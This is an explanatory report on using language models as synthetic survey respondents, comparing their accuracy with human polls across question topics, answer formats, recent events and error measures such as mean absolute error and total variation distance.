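# Where Language Models Predict Survey Answers Least Reliably: Variation by Question Type, Topic and Format

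## How a language model stands in for survey respondents, and how its accuracy is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to follow others. Much of that text consists of people writing about politics, religion, money and one another, so a model can often guess plausibly how a certain kind of person would answer a survey question. In silicon sampling, a researcher describes one person at a time to the model, has it answer the questionnaire as that person would, and counts the answers as if they had come from an ordinary poll. The model's stand-in for each person is called a synthetic respondent.

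Language models have drawn interest as stand-ins for survey respondents largely because polls have become expensive and fewer people agree to take part. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, noted that some startups had reached high valuations by mid-2025 with AI models meant to replace human respondents. Morris was writing for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people and so has a stake in the matter. The accuracy of synthetic answers is hard to state because it varies a great deal from question to question and because "accuracy" can mean several things.

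### The procedure

Researchers usually start with a survey that people have already answered. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. The researchers filled in a template with each person's age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, party, ideology, voter registration and interest in politics. The resulting description, called a persona, might tell the model that the year is 2016 and that it is a 52-year-old divorced white woman with a high school diploma and an income of $50,000, a registered Republican who is slightly conservative and sometimes follows politics.

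The prompt then gives the question and its answer options or scale. Bisbee and colleagues asked the model to rate 16 social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), a format called a feeling thermometer, and told it to use only the political knowledge such a person would have. They repeated this 30 times for every person, because a model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on each run. This produced 3.6 million ratings.

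The last step is the same as in any poll. If the original survey has weights, which correct for groups that are over- or under-represented among the people who took part, each synthetic respondent takes over the weight of the person it copies, and the researcher tabulates the weighted answers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, who coined the term silicon sampling, explained why it matters whose traits go into the personas. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, so a model without personas gives the opinions of a skewed crowd. Writing V for a vote and B for a person's background, the estimate is

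P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

The model estimates how people with a given background vote, and the survey supplies how common that background is. Good personas therefore ensure only that the mix of people is right. If the model is wrong about how moderate churchgoers vote, the error remains even when the personas include the right share of them.

Researchers also have to decide how many questions to put in each prompt. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 asked questions singly or in small batches, each in a fresh session, while 17 requested many answers in one long prompt (eight did both). They then compared the two approaches using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, and 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. Using one long prompt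 cut the running time from 335 hours to 50 and the cost from about $604 to $302, with no loss of accuracy. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out another drawback of asking questions separately. Nothing distinguishes two synthetic respondents with the same persona, so their answers to different questions combine at random, whereas among real people of the same age and sex, those who disapprove of divorce may also be the ones who disapprove of abortion.

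Two related methods differ from this one. With a distribution prompt, the researcher asks the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option, without simulating individual respondents. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers or interview. The polling company Gallup is experimenting with agents of this kind, based on in-depth interviews with members of its US panel.

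### Topline, subgroup and individual

A model's predictions can be checked at three levels: the topline, which is the share of the whole sample that chooses each answer; the shares within subgroups, such as women or Republicans; and the answers of particular people. A model can match the topline and still be wrong about most individuals. Individual-level accuracy is usually measured as the percentage of cases in which the synthetic respondent gives the same answer as the person it copies.

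To illustrate the difference, suppose 200 people, half of them under 50, answer a yes-or-no question, and two models answer it using personas that mention only age.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, whole sample | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yes, under 50 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Yes, 50 and over | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Expected share of individual answers matched | – | 58% | 52% |

Both models have a perfect topline. Model A, however, turns a 20-point gap between the generations into one of 80 points. Model B has the generations exactly right and still matches a given person barely more often than a coin toss would, since a person's age is a poor guide to which side of a 60–40 split they are on. (For the under-50s, the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 with Model B, and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 with Model A.)

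Model A predicts individual answers better because it exaggerates the differences between groups. Predicting the majority answer for everyone in a group is right more often than reproducing the group's split. A model that made every younger persona answer yes and every older one no would be right for 60% of individuals, but its results would wrongly suggest that age fully determines the answer. A high score at one level is therefore no evidence of a high score at another, and may even come at the expense of it.

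Real tests show the same pattern. In the data of Bisbee and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5's average ratings were close to the human averages for the whole sample, but were off by 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale within groups defined by party and race. The Democrats it simulated rated liberals higher, and conservatives lower, than real Democrats do. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) also found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

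The synthetic Singaporeans of Lam and colleagues gave the same answer as their individual human counterparts only about 40% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the accuracy of giving everybody the most common answer to each question. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides this baseline for a Taiwanese election survey, where it would have scored 46.6%. The best of the three models tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, predicted 52.1% of answers correctly. Its advantage was 5.5 percentage points, and it had seen each person's answers to as many as 28 other questions.

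A model that did well at all three levels could still combine answers in ways that hardly any human does. Kumagae and Kaneko tested six models for this, using 100 questions from each of two US surveys. For every human respondent, they found the most similar synthetic respondent and compared its distance from that human with the distance to the nearest other human. A score of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers the population as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A simple method that drew each answer separately from the human percentages, ignoring which answers go together, did better, at 1.16. The comparison is a little unfair because the simple method had access to the human results, and some larger models and richer prompts did close the gap. But none of them matched a statistical model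 that also preserved the correlations between pairs of questions.

### Measuring the gap between two sets of answers

Most head-to-head tests compare toplines (the overall percentage choosing each answer), and they commonly use two measures. If people split 40/35/25 on a three-option question and the model's simulated respondents split 70/25/5, the gaps are 30, 10 and 20 percentage points.

Mean absolute error is the average of these gaps: (30 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 20 points. Total variation distance is half their sum, with the shares written as fractions: (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. A value of 0.30 means that 30 of every 100 synthetic respondents would have to change their answer, in this case from the first option to one of the others, for the model's split to match the human one.

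Total variation distance and mean absolute error can rank questions differently, because mean absolute error depends on the number of options. With k options, and shares as fractions, the total variation distance equals k/2 times the mean absolute error. A distance of 0.30 corresponds to a mean absolute error of 30 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, 20 points with three options and 6 points with ten. Comparing question types by mean absolute error alone therefore tends to make predictions look more accurate on questions with many options.

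Neither measure accounts for the order of the answer options. The error is the same whether a third of the sample moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" or to "strongly disagree". For numeric scales, researchers often compare averages instead and divide the gap by the standard deviation of the human answers, a measure of their spread. Lam and colleagues found a moderate average gap of 0.40 standard deviations over 27 questions when they asked the questions in small batches. But an average can be tolerable when the distribution is badly wrong, and the synthetic answers had only 24% of the human spread. When asked whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled, real Singaporeans averaged 2.5 on a ten-point scale, with plenty of disagreement, while every synthetic Singaporean answered 1, "never".

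### How the dispute began

The early evidence for silicon sampling came from American elections. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a first-person backstory for each ANES participant, ended it with the words "In 2016, I voted for" (or 2012, or 2020), and recorded the probability the model gave each candidate's name. The average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, compared with 40.4% among the human respondents. For Donald Trump, it was 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training text ended.

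Argyle and colleagues were more impressed by the individual matches. GPT-3 picked the candidate that the person reported voting for in 85 to 89% of cases, depending on the year. The figure was 97% among strong partisans but between 53% and 62% among pure independents, not far above chance. This difference between partisans and independents deserves more weight than the overall figure, because the backstories included party and ideology. A strong Republican's vote is easy to predict from that information, and when the backstory included no such clue, the model had little else on which to base a prediction. They concluded that researchers of US politics could confidently use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

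Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 answer feeling thermometer questions. Every synthetic average fell within one standard deviation of the human one, but that is a generous standard on a scale where people differ so widely. The synthetic answers also varied too little. Detecting whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012 would take 129 respondents according to the human data, but only 16 according to the synthetic data. A researcher who relied on the synthetic data would therefore plan a survey far too small to detect the change.

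Bisbee and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how ratings vary with one trait when the others stay fixed. Of the resulting coefficients, 48% differed significantly between human and synthetic data. In 32% of those cases the sign reversed, so a trait associated with warmer ratings among people was associated with colder ones among synthetic respondents, or vice versa. Leaving politics out of the persona greatly increased the error in ratings of parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gays and lesbians, whereas leaving out demographics made almost no difference. They also ran one prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model, and the ratings shifted. On the line they fitted through the two sets, a rating of 0 in April corresponded to about 19 in July.

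These two papers still frame the argument, but their numbers do not show how things stand now. GPT-3 is six years old, and the original version of ChatGPT 3.5 that Bisbee and colleagues tested was available only until September 2023. Some of the faults have outlived the models. The shrunken spread in Singapore comes from GPT-5.4, although that model too is older than the strongest ones of December 2026. As for elections, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races, in which synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and polling averages by 6.4. (Both are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight.)

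Yet synthetic respondents do very well on some questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, also for Verasight, reports that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was as much as 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. The range was even wider in the Taiwanese test, where Ku and colleagues' three models averaged 67% correct on which party would do most to improve welfare and 23% on where people placed themselves between independence and unification with China. The independence question used an eleven-point scale, which makes exact matches harder. But a conventional statistical method, trained on the answers of about 960 other respondents, got 56% right on the independence question, while it did no better than the language models on welfare. The language models therefore failed to use available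 information that could predict people's views on independence.

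## Error by topic and by answer type in one omnibus survey

An omnibus survey puts unrelated questions from many clients to one sample, so it is convenient for seeing how a model's error varies from question to question. In December 2025, Verasight, which sells surveys of people, invited pollsters and market researchers to send in questions and put them to 2,000 US adults from its online panel. The topics included the state of democracy, meal-delivery apps and whether respondents thought they could beat a velociraptor in a fight. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compares the human answers with those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

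The test used silicon sampling in its usual form. Each of the 2,000 people had a matching persona with their age, gender, race, education, income, state, ideology, party and vote in the 2024 presidential election. GPT-5.2 received every question in a separate call and had to choose from the listed options. Of the 63 questions, 52 allowed only one answer. The other 11 were select-all-that-apply questions, and the model did so poorly on these that Morris and Leff excluded them from their main analysis.

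### Single-answer questions

The 52 single-answer questions had 305 answer options between them, and the mean absolute error across those options was 14.5 percentage points. It was lowest for politics, at 12.1 points, and highest for health care, at 23.4, with education, technology, society and daily life in between. Individual questions differed far more than topics did. These are the best and worst that Morris and Leff list:

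| Question | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism is working for the average American | 3.4 |
| Interest in visiting a hypothetical "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 |
| Who is responsible for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| How customer service is changing | 27 |
| Whether workers who are good with AI are less likely to lose their jobs | 29 |
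| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees as much as traditional ones | 33 |

Morris and Leff say the worst-predicted questions are about personal experiences and preferences. That fits the medical care question, but the online degree question asks what people believe about employers, and the AI question asks for a forecast.

Verasight also published full results for three questions, each of which 1,000 people answered. The two error columns below follow from its percentages.

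| Question and options | People (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Model's mean absolute error | Error if every option got an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of a degree in the job market (extremely, somewhat, neither, somewhat unimportant, very unimportant) | 20 / 43 / 23 / 10 / 5 | 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 23 | 10 |
| How often it was easy to get needed health care (always, usually, sometimes, never) | 43 / 35 / 15 / 7 | 0 / 40 / 60 / 0 | 25 | 14 |
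| How often respondents unplug from all devices (daily, a few times a week, a few times a month, rarely, never) | 25 / 21 / 11 / 26 / 16 | 0 / 14 / 53 / 34 / 0 | 14 | 9 |

On all three questions, dividing the sample equally among the options would have been more accurate than using the model. All 1,000 synthetic respondents called a degree "somewhat important", whatever their age, income, education or party.

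The model's total variation distances on the unplugging and health care questions are almost identical, at 0.49 and 0.50, although its mean absolute error is much smaller on unplugging. The unplugging question had two further options, "other" and "I would rather not say", which almost nobody chose, and including them lowers the average. The worst questions in the first table must also have had few options, since a mean absolute error of 33 points is impossible with more than six.

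The comparison of topics has the same weakness. If health care questions typically had four options and political questions seven, equal total variation distances would make the mean absolute error 1.75 times as large for health care as for politics. The reported ratio is 1.93. The number of options probably does not differ that much between the two topics, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap.

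### Two conditions for success

Morris and Leff propose that a model needs two conditions to imitate a survey well. Its training data must contain information about how different groups think or behave on the subject, and demographic groups must differ predictably in their answers. Black Lives Matter meets both conditions because Americans argue about it constantly and divide over it by party. They expect demographics to be of little help in predicting whether someone would choose a pumpkin spice latte or ordinary coffee. In their separate coffee survey, *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, the average error was 19.8 points.

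This account is plausible, but the paper describes the best-predicted questions as meeting both conditions and the worst-predicted as meeting neither. Finding out which condition matters would require questions that meet only one.

The model's estimate of interest in Trump Land, a theme park that does not exist, was off by only 3.8 points, although the topic could not have had a long polling record. A strong link between party and opinion seems to have been enough, even without direct information about the question. This was an easy case, though, because the persona included whether the person had voted for Trump.

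Demographics did help to predict answers about access to health care, but GPT-5.2 relied on the wrong trait. Among people aged 18 to 29, 27% told Verasight that it had always been easy to get the care they needed, compared with 67% of those aged 65 and over, so age was a good predictor. GPT-5.2 gave age much less weight and sorted the personas mainly by income. The share of personas answering "usually", the best answer it ever gave, rose from 0% for incomes below $50,000 to 96% for those above $150,000. Among people, the share answering "usually" or "always" rose only from 73% to 84%.

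The model made a similar error on unplugging from devices, turning a small difference between the parties into a large one in the opposite direction. About 93% of synthetic Democrats unplugged at least a few times a month, compared with 53% of synthetic Republicans. Among real people, the figures were 49% for Democrats and 57% for Republicans.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee an accurate prediction either. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) reports an earlier test that asked GPT-5 whether each persona would rather deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. Few subjects get more coverage or divide the parties more clearly. The model also had each person's party, ideology, turnout record and opinion of Trump's tariffs, but it still missed by 11.3 points.

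The topics are especially hard to compare because the personas included each person's 2024 vote. For a political question, that vote is almost an earlier answer on the same subject. The personas had nothing comparable for health care, such as whether the person had insurance or a chronic illness. The gap between 12.1 and 23.4 points may therefore partly reflect what the researchers told the model about each person. Bisbee and colleagues had already found, with ChatGPT 3.5, that errors on political groups rose sharply once they removed politics from the personas. Running the omnibus questions again without the vote would show how much of the gap remains.

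The second condition may come partly from the method. Models asked for a single answer tend to give the most likely one almost every time, so any variety in the results has to come from differences between personas. If 60% of every demographic group agrees with a statement, nearly all the synthetic respondents will tend to agree, although a model could in principle get the topline right by having 60% of them agree.

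Suppose half the sample are Democrats and half Republicans, and the model always gives the majority answer of the persona's party. If 95% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans agree with a statement, the human and synthetic toplines are both 50%. If 60% of each party agrees, the human topline is 60% and the synthetic one is 100%. The model gives the correct majority answer for each party in both cases, but in the first case polarization hides its failure to vary answers within each party.

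A fair test would hold the wording and number of options constant, vary the personas, and separately measure how well demographics predict each answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) addresses the last of these by comparing models with a simple prediction from demographics. Morris and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 give a probability for each option and reduced the average error to 6.6 points. But they also changed the rest of the procedure and asked only 16 questions, all political, so their result cannot separate the two conditions either.

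### What a slope of 0.82 means

Morris and Leff also fitted a straight line to the 305 options to predict the model's share from the human share, and its slope was 0.82. If one option was 10 points more popular than another among people, it was on average 8.2 points more popular among synthetic respondents. They concluded that the model makes extreme shares less extreme and defaults to more even distributions when it is uncertain.

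A slope below 1 does mean that the model understates high shares and overstates low ones on average, but not that its distributions are more even overall. For a fitted line of this kind,

slope = r × (standard deviation of the model's shares / standard deviation of the human shares),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of shares. If both sets are equally spread out and r is 0.82, the slope is 0.82. But if r is only 0.6, the same slope means that the model's shares are 37% *more* spread out than the human ones. Random errors in the model's shares have this effect: they lower the correlation and widen the spread in proportion, which leaves the slope about where it was.

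On the three questions that Verasight published in full, GPT-5.2 gave 0% to eight of the 16 options, although between 5% and 43% of people chose each of them. The slope from predicting the model's share from the human share does not reveal this error. It is 0.99, which would suggest that the model's shares are neither too even nor too extreme, but it is that high only because the model's shares are 2.2 times as spread out as the human ones, which offsets a correlation of just 0.44. Predicting the human share from the model's share, as someone with only synthetic data has to do, gives a slope of 0.20. Three questions cannot represent all 52, but on these three GPT-5.2 spread its answers less evenly than people did.

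The line also accounts for little of the error. The average option had a share of about 17%, and the line pulls other shares towards that figure. On average, the model would predict 52% for an option that 60% of people chose and 7% for one that 5% chose. These shifts are small compared with an average error of 14.5 points, so most of the error must come from individual options that lie far above or below the line.

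An extreme share, close to 0 or 100%, is also different from an extreme answer, such as "always" or "never". In the three published questions, GPT-5.2 never chose the option at either end of the scale, although between 25% and 50% of people did. This produced extreme shares, because all its answers fell between the two ends.

Other models also don't use the full range of a scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire using the profiles of Lithuanian employees. The models' answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for the employees.

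Asking for probabilities can produce a different error. Morris and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 gave a probability for each option, its predictions for both parties were too close to an even split, with Republicans not conservative enough and Democrats not liberal enough. Morris and Leff had inferred this flattening from the slope.

### Select-all-that-apply questions

The select-all questions in the omnibus survey had 77 options. GPT-5.2 never selected 24 of them for any persona. For 27 options, more than 5% of people selected the option but fewer than 1% of synthetic respondents did. Morris and Leff found four options that over 30% of people selected and the model never did. In the worst case, 40% of people selected an option that the model selected for none of the 1,000 personas to whom the question applied. The model usually returned only one or two options, and it sometimes combined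 a real option with "none of the above".

These questions are harder because each option requires a separate decision. One select-all question asked which of seven animals, from a rat and a house cat to a gorilla, people could defeat unarmed. Choosing one animal does not rule out the others, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible responses, including none at all, compared with seven for a single-answer question with the same options.

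If a model returns only the options that each persona is more likely than not to choose, many common answers disappear. For example, an option that 40% of every group would choose gets a topline of 0%.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested whether separate decisions would help. Doudkin declares a commercial interest in synthetic panels, although the results count against the usual way of validating them. The main analysis used US questions on media use and life events and a German question on political issues. Up to five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered as personas with four demographic traits. For each persona, Doudkin asked the models once for the set of options that applied and once for the probability of every option.

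Counting each option once for each model that was given it, there were 128 cases. When the models returned sets of options, 66 of these cases received no selections. Two of the five models that answered the life-events question produced nobody who had been to an emergency room, although 22.1% of real respondents had. When the models returned probabilities instead, every option received some weight, but Doudkin points out that this is almost automatic because any number above zero counts.

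The reduction in error is better evidence. On the two US questions, probabilities reduced the mean absolute error by 4.5 to 7.3 points in all eight comparisons. On the German question, which allowed at most two choices, two of the three models did worse with probabilities. They rated so many issues as likely that their answers amounted to 6.2 and 7.6 choices per person, whereas real people made 1.9 on average. After Doudkin scaled the probabilities down to respect the limit, the probabilities produced less error than the sets for these two models too.

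The models also had more accurate information about the population than their sets of answers reflected. When Doudkin asked them directly for the national percentages, without personas, the average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the sets. Asking directly produced a lower error in all nine comparisons.

Models also tend to choose too few options when they aren't imitating people. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 select-all questions with known correct answers, on subjects such as law and biomedicine. The best model chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time, and nearly all of them tended to select too few options. The researchers suspect this is because models are mostly trained and tested on questions with one correct answer.

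They also tried several remedies on three of the models. Telling a model to examine each option in turn, within the same prompt, did not help, and the share of fully correct sets went from 33% to 30.5%. Telling it how many answers were correct raised the share to 54%. Splitting each question into several single-answer questions raised it to 45.5%, which suggests that a model needs a separate question for each decision.

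People take shortcuts with checklists as well. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, report an experiment in which the Pew Research Center asked 4,581 US adults about misfortunes such as losing a job or going bankrupt. Half of them saw a checklist, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The yes-or-no format produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average. The share who reported paying too much to a mechanic or home repairer was 36% with the checklist and 52% with the yes-or-no format. Lau and Kennedy consider the higher figures more accurate because people have little reason to invent such experiences.

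The human benchmark for a select-all question therefore also depends on the format, and a model that judges each option separately may predict higher percentages than people give on a checklist, even if its judgments are right. But this cannot explain the omnibus survey result, because the format hardly changed the order of the items in Pew's experiment, whereas GPT-5.2 ranked last an option that 40% of people had chosen.

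### An earlier comparison of facts and opinions

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, divided survey material differently, into objective facts about people and their subjective attitudes. They used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. For the objective part, they had the model draw 30 random samples of 200 people from the 2020 US population. The samples were 49.9% female, close to the census figure of 50.9%, and had about the right average age. But 38% lived in rural areas, compared with 20% in reality, and too few were white, poorly educated or at either end of the income range.

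For the subjective part, GPT-3.5 answered questions about income inequality and gender roles using the demographics of World Values Survey respondents. On two ten-point questions about income, its average answers differed from the human averages by 0.9 and 0.1 points, but its answers had less than half the spread. Human answers clustered in the middle and at both extremes, while GPT-3.5's answers had a single peak. The errors did not lean consistently to the left or right.

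Comparing the two parts cannot show whether facts are easier to predict than opinions, because the model invented people in one and answered for given people in the other. In the omnibus survey, GPT-5.2 missed by 25 points on access to health care, which is about experience rather than opinion. A small check by Zhou and colleagues on the objective part gives a more lasting result. When they asked GPT-3.5 directly what share of Americans were Black, it correctly gave figures just above 12%, but in one of the samples it generated, the share was 21%.

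## Recent events, seldom-asked questions and tests of knowledge

GPT-3.5 could give the share of Americans who are Black because that figure is common in its training text. Pollsters have also published thousands of approval ratings for Donald Trump, so a model can come close to the next one by roughly repeating earlier results. If pollsters have rarely or never asked about a proposal, the model has to infer an answer from what people write about related subjects. It has no information about events after its training cut-off, the date when its training text ends, unless the prompt or a web search provides some.

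This explanation is hard to test because the most frequently polled questions also tend to divide people by party. Morris and colleagues estimate that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in Trump approval and in voting intention for Congress. A model trained without any Trump polls could therefore still predict approval of him well if the persona included party.

### A new question about housing

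In June 2025, Morris asked three questions of 1,500 US adults and of AI personas with the same traits. Two were standard questions about Trump's job performance and the vote for Congress. The third asked whether to limit the local zoning rules that stop developers from building apartments and townhouses. It came from a debate about the "Abundance Agenda", a set of proposals for building more housing and infrastructure. That debate began after the training cut-off of GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate OpenAI model in the test.

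GPT-4o-mini had 39% of people approving of Trump, compared with 42% in the human survey, and its mean absolute error on that question was about 4 points. On zoning, it put the wrong side ahead:

| | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules to build more homes | 28% | 59% |
| Keep local zoning rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

The total variation distance is 0.31, about three times as large as for Trump approval. The missing "don't know" answers explain only part of this distance. Among people who had an opinion, 39% wanted to limit the rules, so the model would still have been 20 points off if the survey had left out people without one.

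One question put to a small, old model is weak evidence. Zoning is also a poor test of novelty because it does not divide people neatly by party, and either the novelty or the lack of a clear party divide could have caused the error.

### Sixteen questions for the THESEUS agents

Morris and colleagues later built a more elaborate system, THESEUS, to give synthetic polling its best chance. It has 1,000 agents, each with the demographics and location of an adult citizen in US Census records. Statistical models fitted to about 15,000 Verasight interviews then predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news habits. GPT-5.4 receives this profile and estimates the probability of each possible answer to 16 questions, and the researchers weight the results as they would for an ordinary poll. Verasight calls the agents digital twins, although none is built from one person's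 own answers.

The human benchmark came from the same 15,000 interviews. The model was not given the answers it had to predict, but the agents' mix of parties and ideologies came from the same people whose answers it had to predict. This makes the test easier than predicting a different company's poll.

In the table below, the last column follows from the mean absolute error and the number of options.

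| Question | Options | Mean absolute error (points) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 0.32 |
| Trade-off between tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of considering a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 0.25 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 0.14 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 0.13 |
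| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 0.16 |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 0.16 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high incomes | 6 | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack on the Capitol | 3 | 5.4 | 0.08 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 0.13 |
| Changing elections to bring more parties into Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 0.08 |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of tax money | 3 | 4.6 | 0.07 |
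| Likelihood of voting in 2026 | 5 | 4.3 | 0.11 |
| Easier immigration for high-skill workers | 5 | 4.1 | 0.10 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 0.03 |

The average error was 6.6 points. To find out how small an error could reasonably be, Morris and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 people from the human data and measured how far each sample's results were from the full results. The agents' errors were almost as small on Trump approval and the vote for Congress, but new polls on these questions come out all the time, so a synthetic one adds little.

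Models can sometimes accurately predict survey answers about recent events, as the two questions about military action show. The model made its largest error in the test on the question about the US strike on Venezuela, which took place in January 2026, after the model's training. Its prediction for the Iran question was the third most accurate of the 16 by total variation distance. Both questions described the event, so the model had the basic facts. For Iran, it had to predict whether people thought the operation was a good use of tax money, and their party helped predict that. For Venezuela, it had to predict how much people had heard about the strike, which depends on how heavily the media covered it and who was paying attention that month.

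Frequent polling on a subject doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. Immigration is among the most polled subjects in American politics, yet the deportation question had an error of 9.2 points. The error was less than half as large for a question on high-skill immigration that referred to the far less familiar Abundance Agenda. The pattern across the 16 questions is rough, but a question's link to party seems to matter at least as much as whether the question is new.

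### Errors within groups, and the Pew study

The agents were much less accurate for each political group than for the country as a whole. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The errors for Democrats and Republicans ran in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the national result.

Verasight has a commercial interest, so it is useful that the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organization, published a similar verdict in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic surveys using digital twins with high-quality polls of the public. The synthetic surveys did a poor job, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has a different stake in the matter,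 because it holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, explains that real people answer all its surveys.

The finding about Black adults fits Morris's first test, in which 85% of Black synthetic respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of Black respondents in the human survey. The finding about Republicans fits less well with THESEUS, whose error was larger for Democrats. The group a model predicts worst may therefore depend on the model and the procedure, so a correction made for one system may not work for another.

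### More agents, newer models and live news

Verasight tried many ways to improve its synthetic polls:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing GPT-4o-mini 50 real people's answers to the same question | Error rose from 4 to 6 points |
| Using o3 or GPT-5 in the 2025 test | Less accurate than GPT-4o-mini |
| Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.4 in THESEUS | About the same overall |
| Combining GPT and Claude models | Almost no change |
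| Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 | Error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points |
| Having THESEUS reason through each profile step by step | Error fell from about 8.0 to 6.7 points |
| Giving every agent a briefing on current news | Worse on most questions |
| Adjusting the agents towards a national estimate | Better, especially on recent events |

The number of agents made so little difference because a larger sample reduces only random error. For a poll of n people or agents,

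average squared error = bias² + variance / n,

where bias is the part of the error that stays the same however many agents there are. Suppose 43% of the public supports a policy and the model's agents would support it 53% of the time. The bias is 10 points. Random error adds at most about 2.2 points with 500 agents and 0.7 with 5,000, so the typical total error falls from √(10² + 2.2²) = 10.2 points to 10.0. A conventional margin of error for the larger sample would be only ±1.4 points, which would make a result that is 10 points off look very precise.

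Averaging the predictions of different models also fails to remove the errors they share. The average can be more accurate than either prediction when one model overestimates support and another underestimates it, but if both overestimate it by 10 points, so does the average. The result for GPT and Claude therefore suggests that models from different companies share many of their errors, perhaps because they learn from similar text.

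The news briefing failed for a different reason. It was meant to tell the agents about events after the training cut-off, but the model used the briefing's picture of the country as a guide to how each agent should answer, which made the agents too alike. For example, if a briefing implies that 55% of the country opposes a policy and the model gives every agent a 55% chance of opposing it, simulated Democrats and Republicans no longer differ on that policy.

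The national estimate, which Morris and colleagues call an anchor, avoids this by leaving the individual prompts unchanged. They separately asked the model to research the subject and estimate the percentage of the population that would give each answer. Then they moved every agent's probability by the same amount on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), until the average was halfway between the agents' original result and the national estimate.

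Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of supporting a policy and another has a 30% chance, for an average of 60%, while a separate national estimate is 40%. The target is then 50%. Subtracting about 0.68 from both log-odds gives 82% and 18%, which average 50%. The method can therefore correct the overall percentage while keeping the agents different, but it cannot correct a wrong gap between groups. The result also depends on the quality of the national estimate, which is itself a guess if nobody has polled the question.

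Giving the model more information about individuals had mixed effects. When Morris and colleagues added turnout records and opinions of Trump's tariffs in a GPT-5 test, the version that was most accurate on the vote for Congress, to within one point, was the least accurate on Trump approval. Adding the tariff opinions helped the model match individuals' answers but made some overall percentages less accurate, probably because the model assigned undecided people to the wrong side.

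A prompt chosen because it best reproduces a known election result may not be the best one for other questions, even closely related ones.

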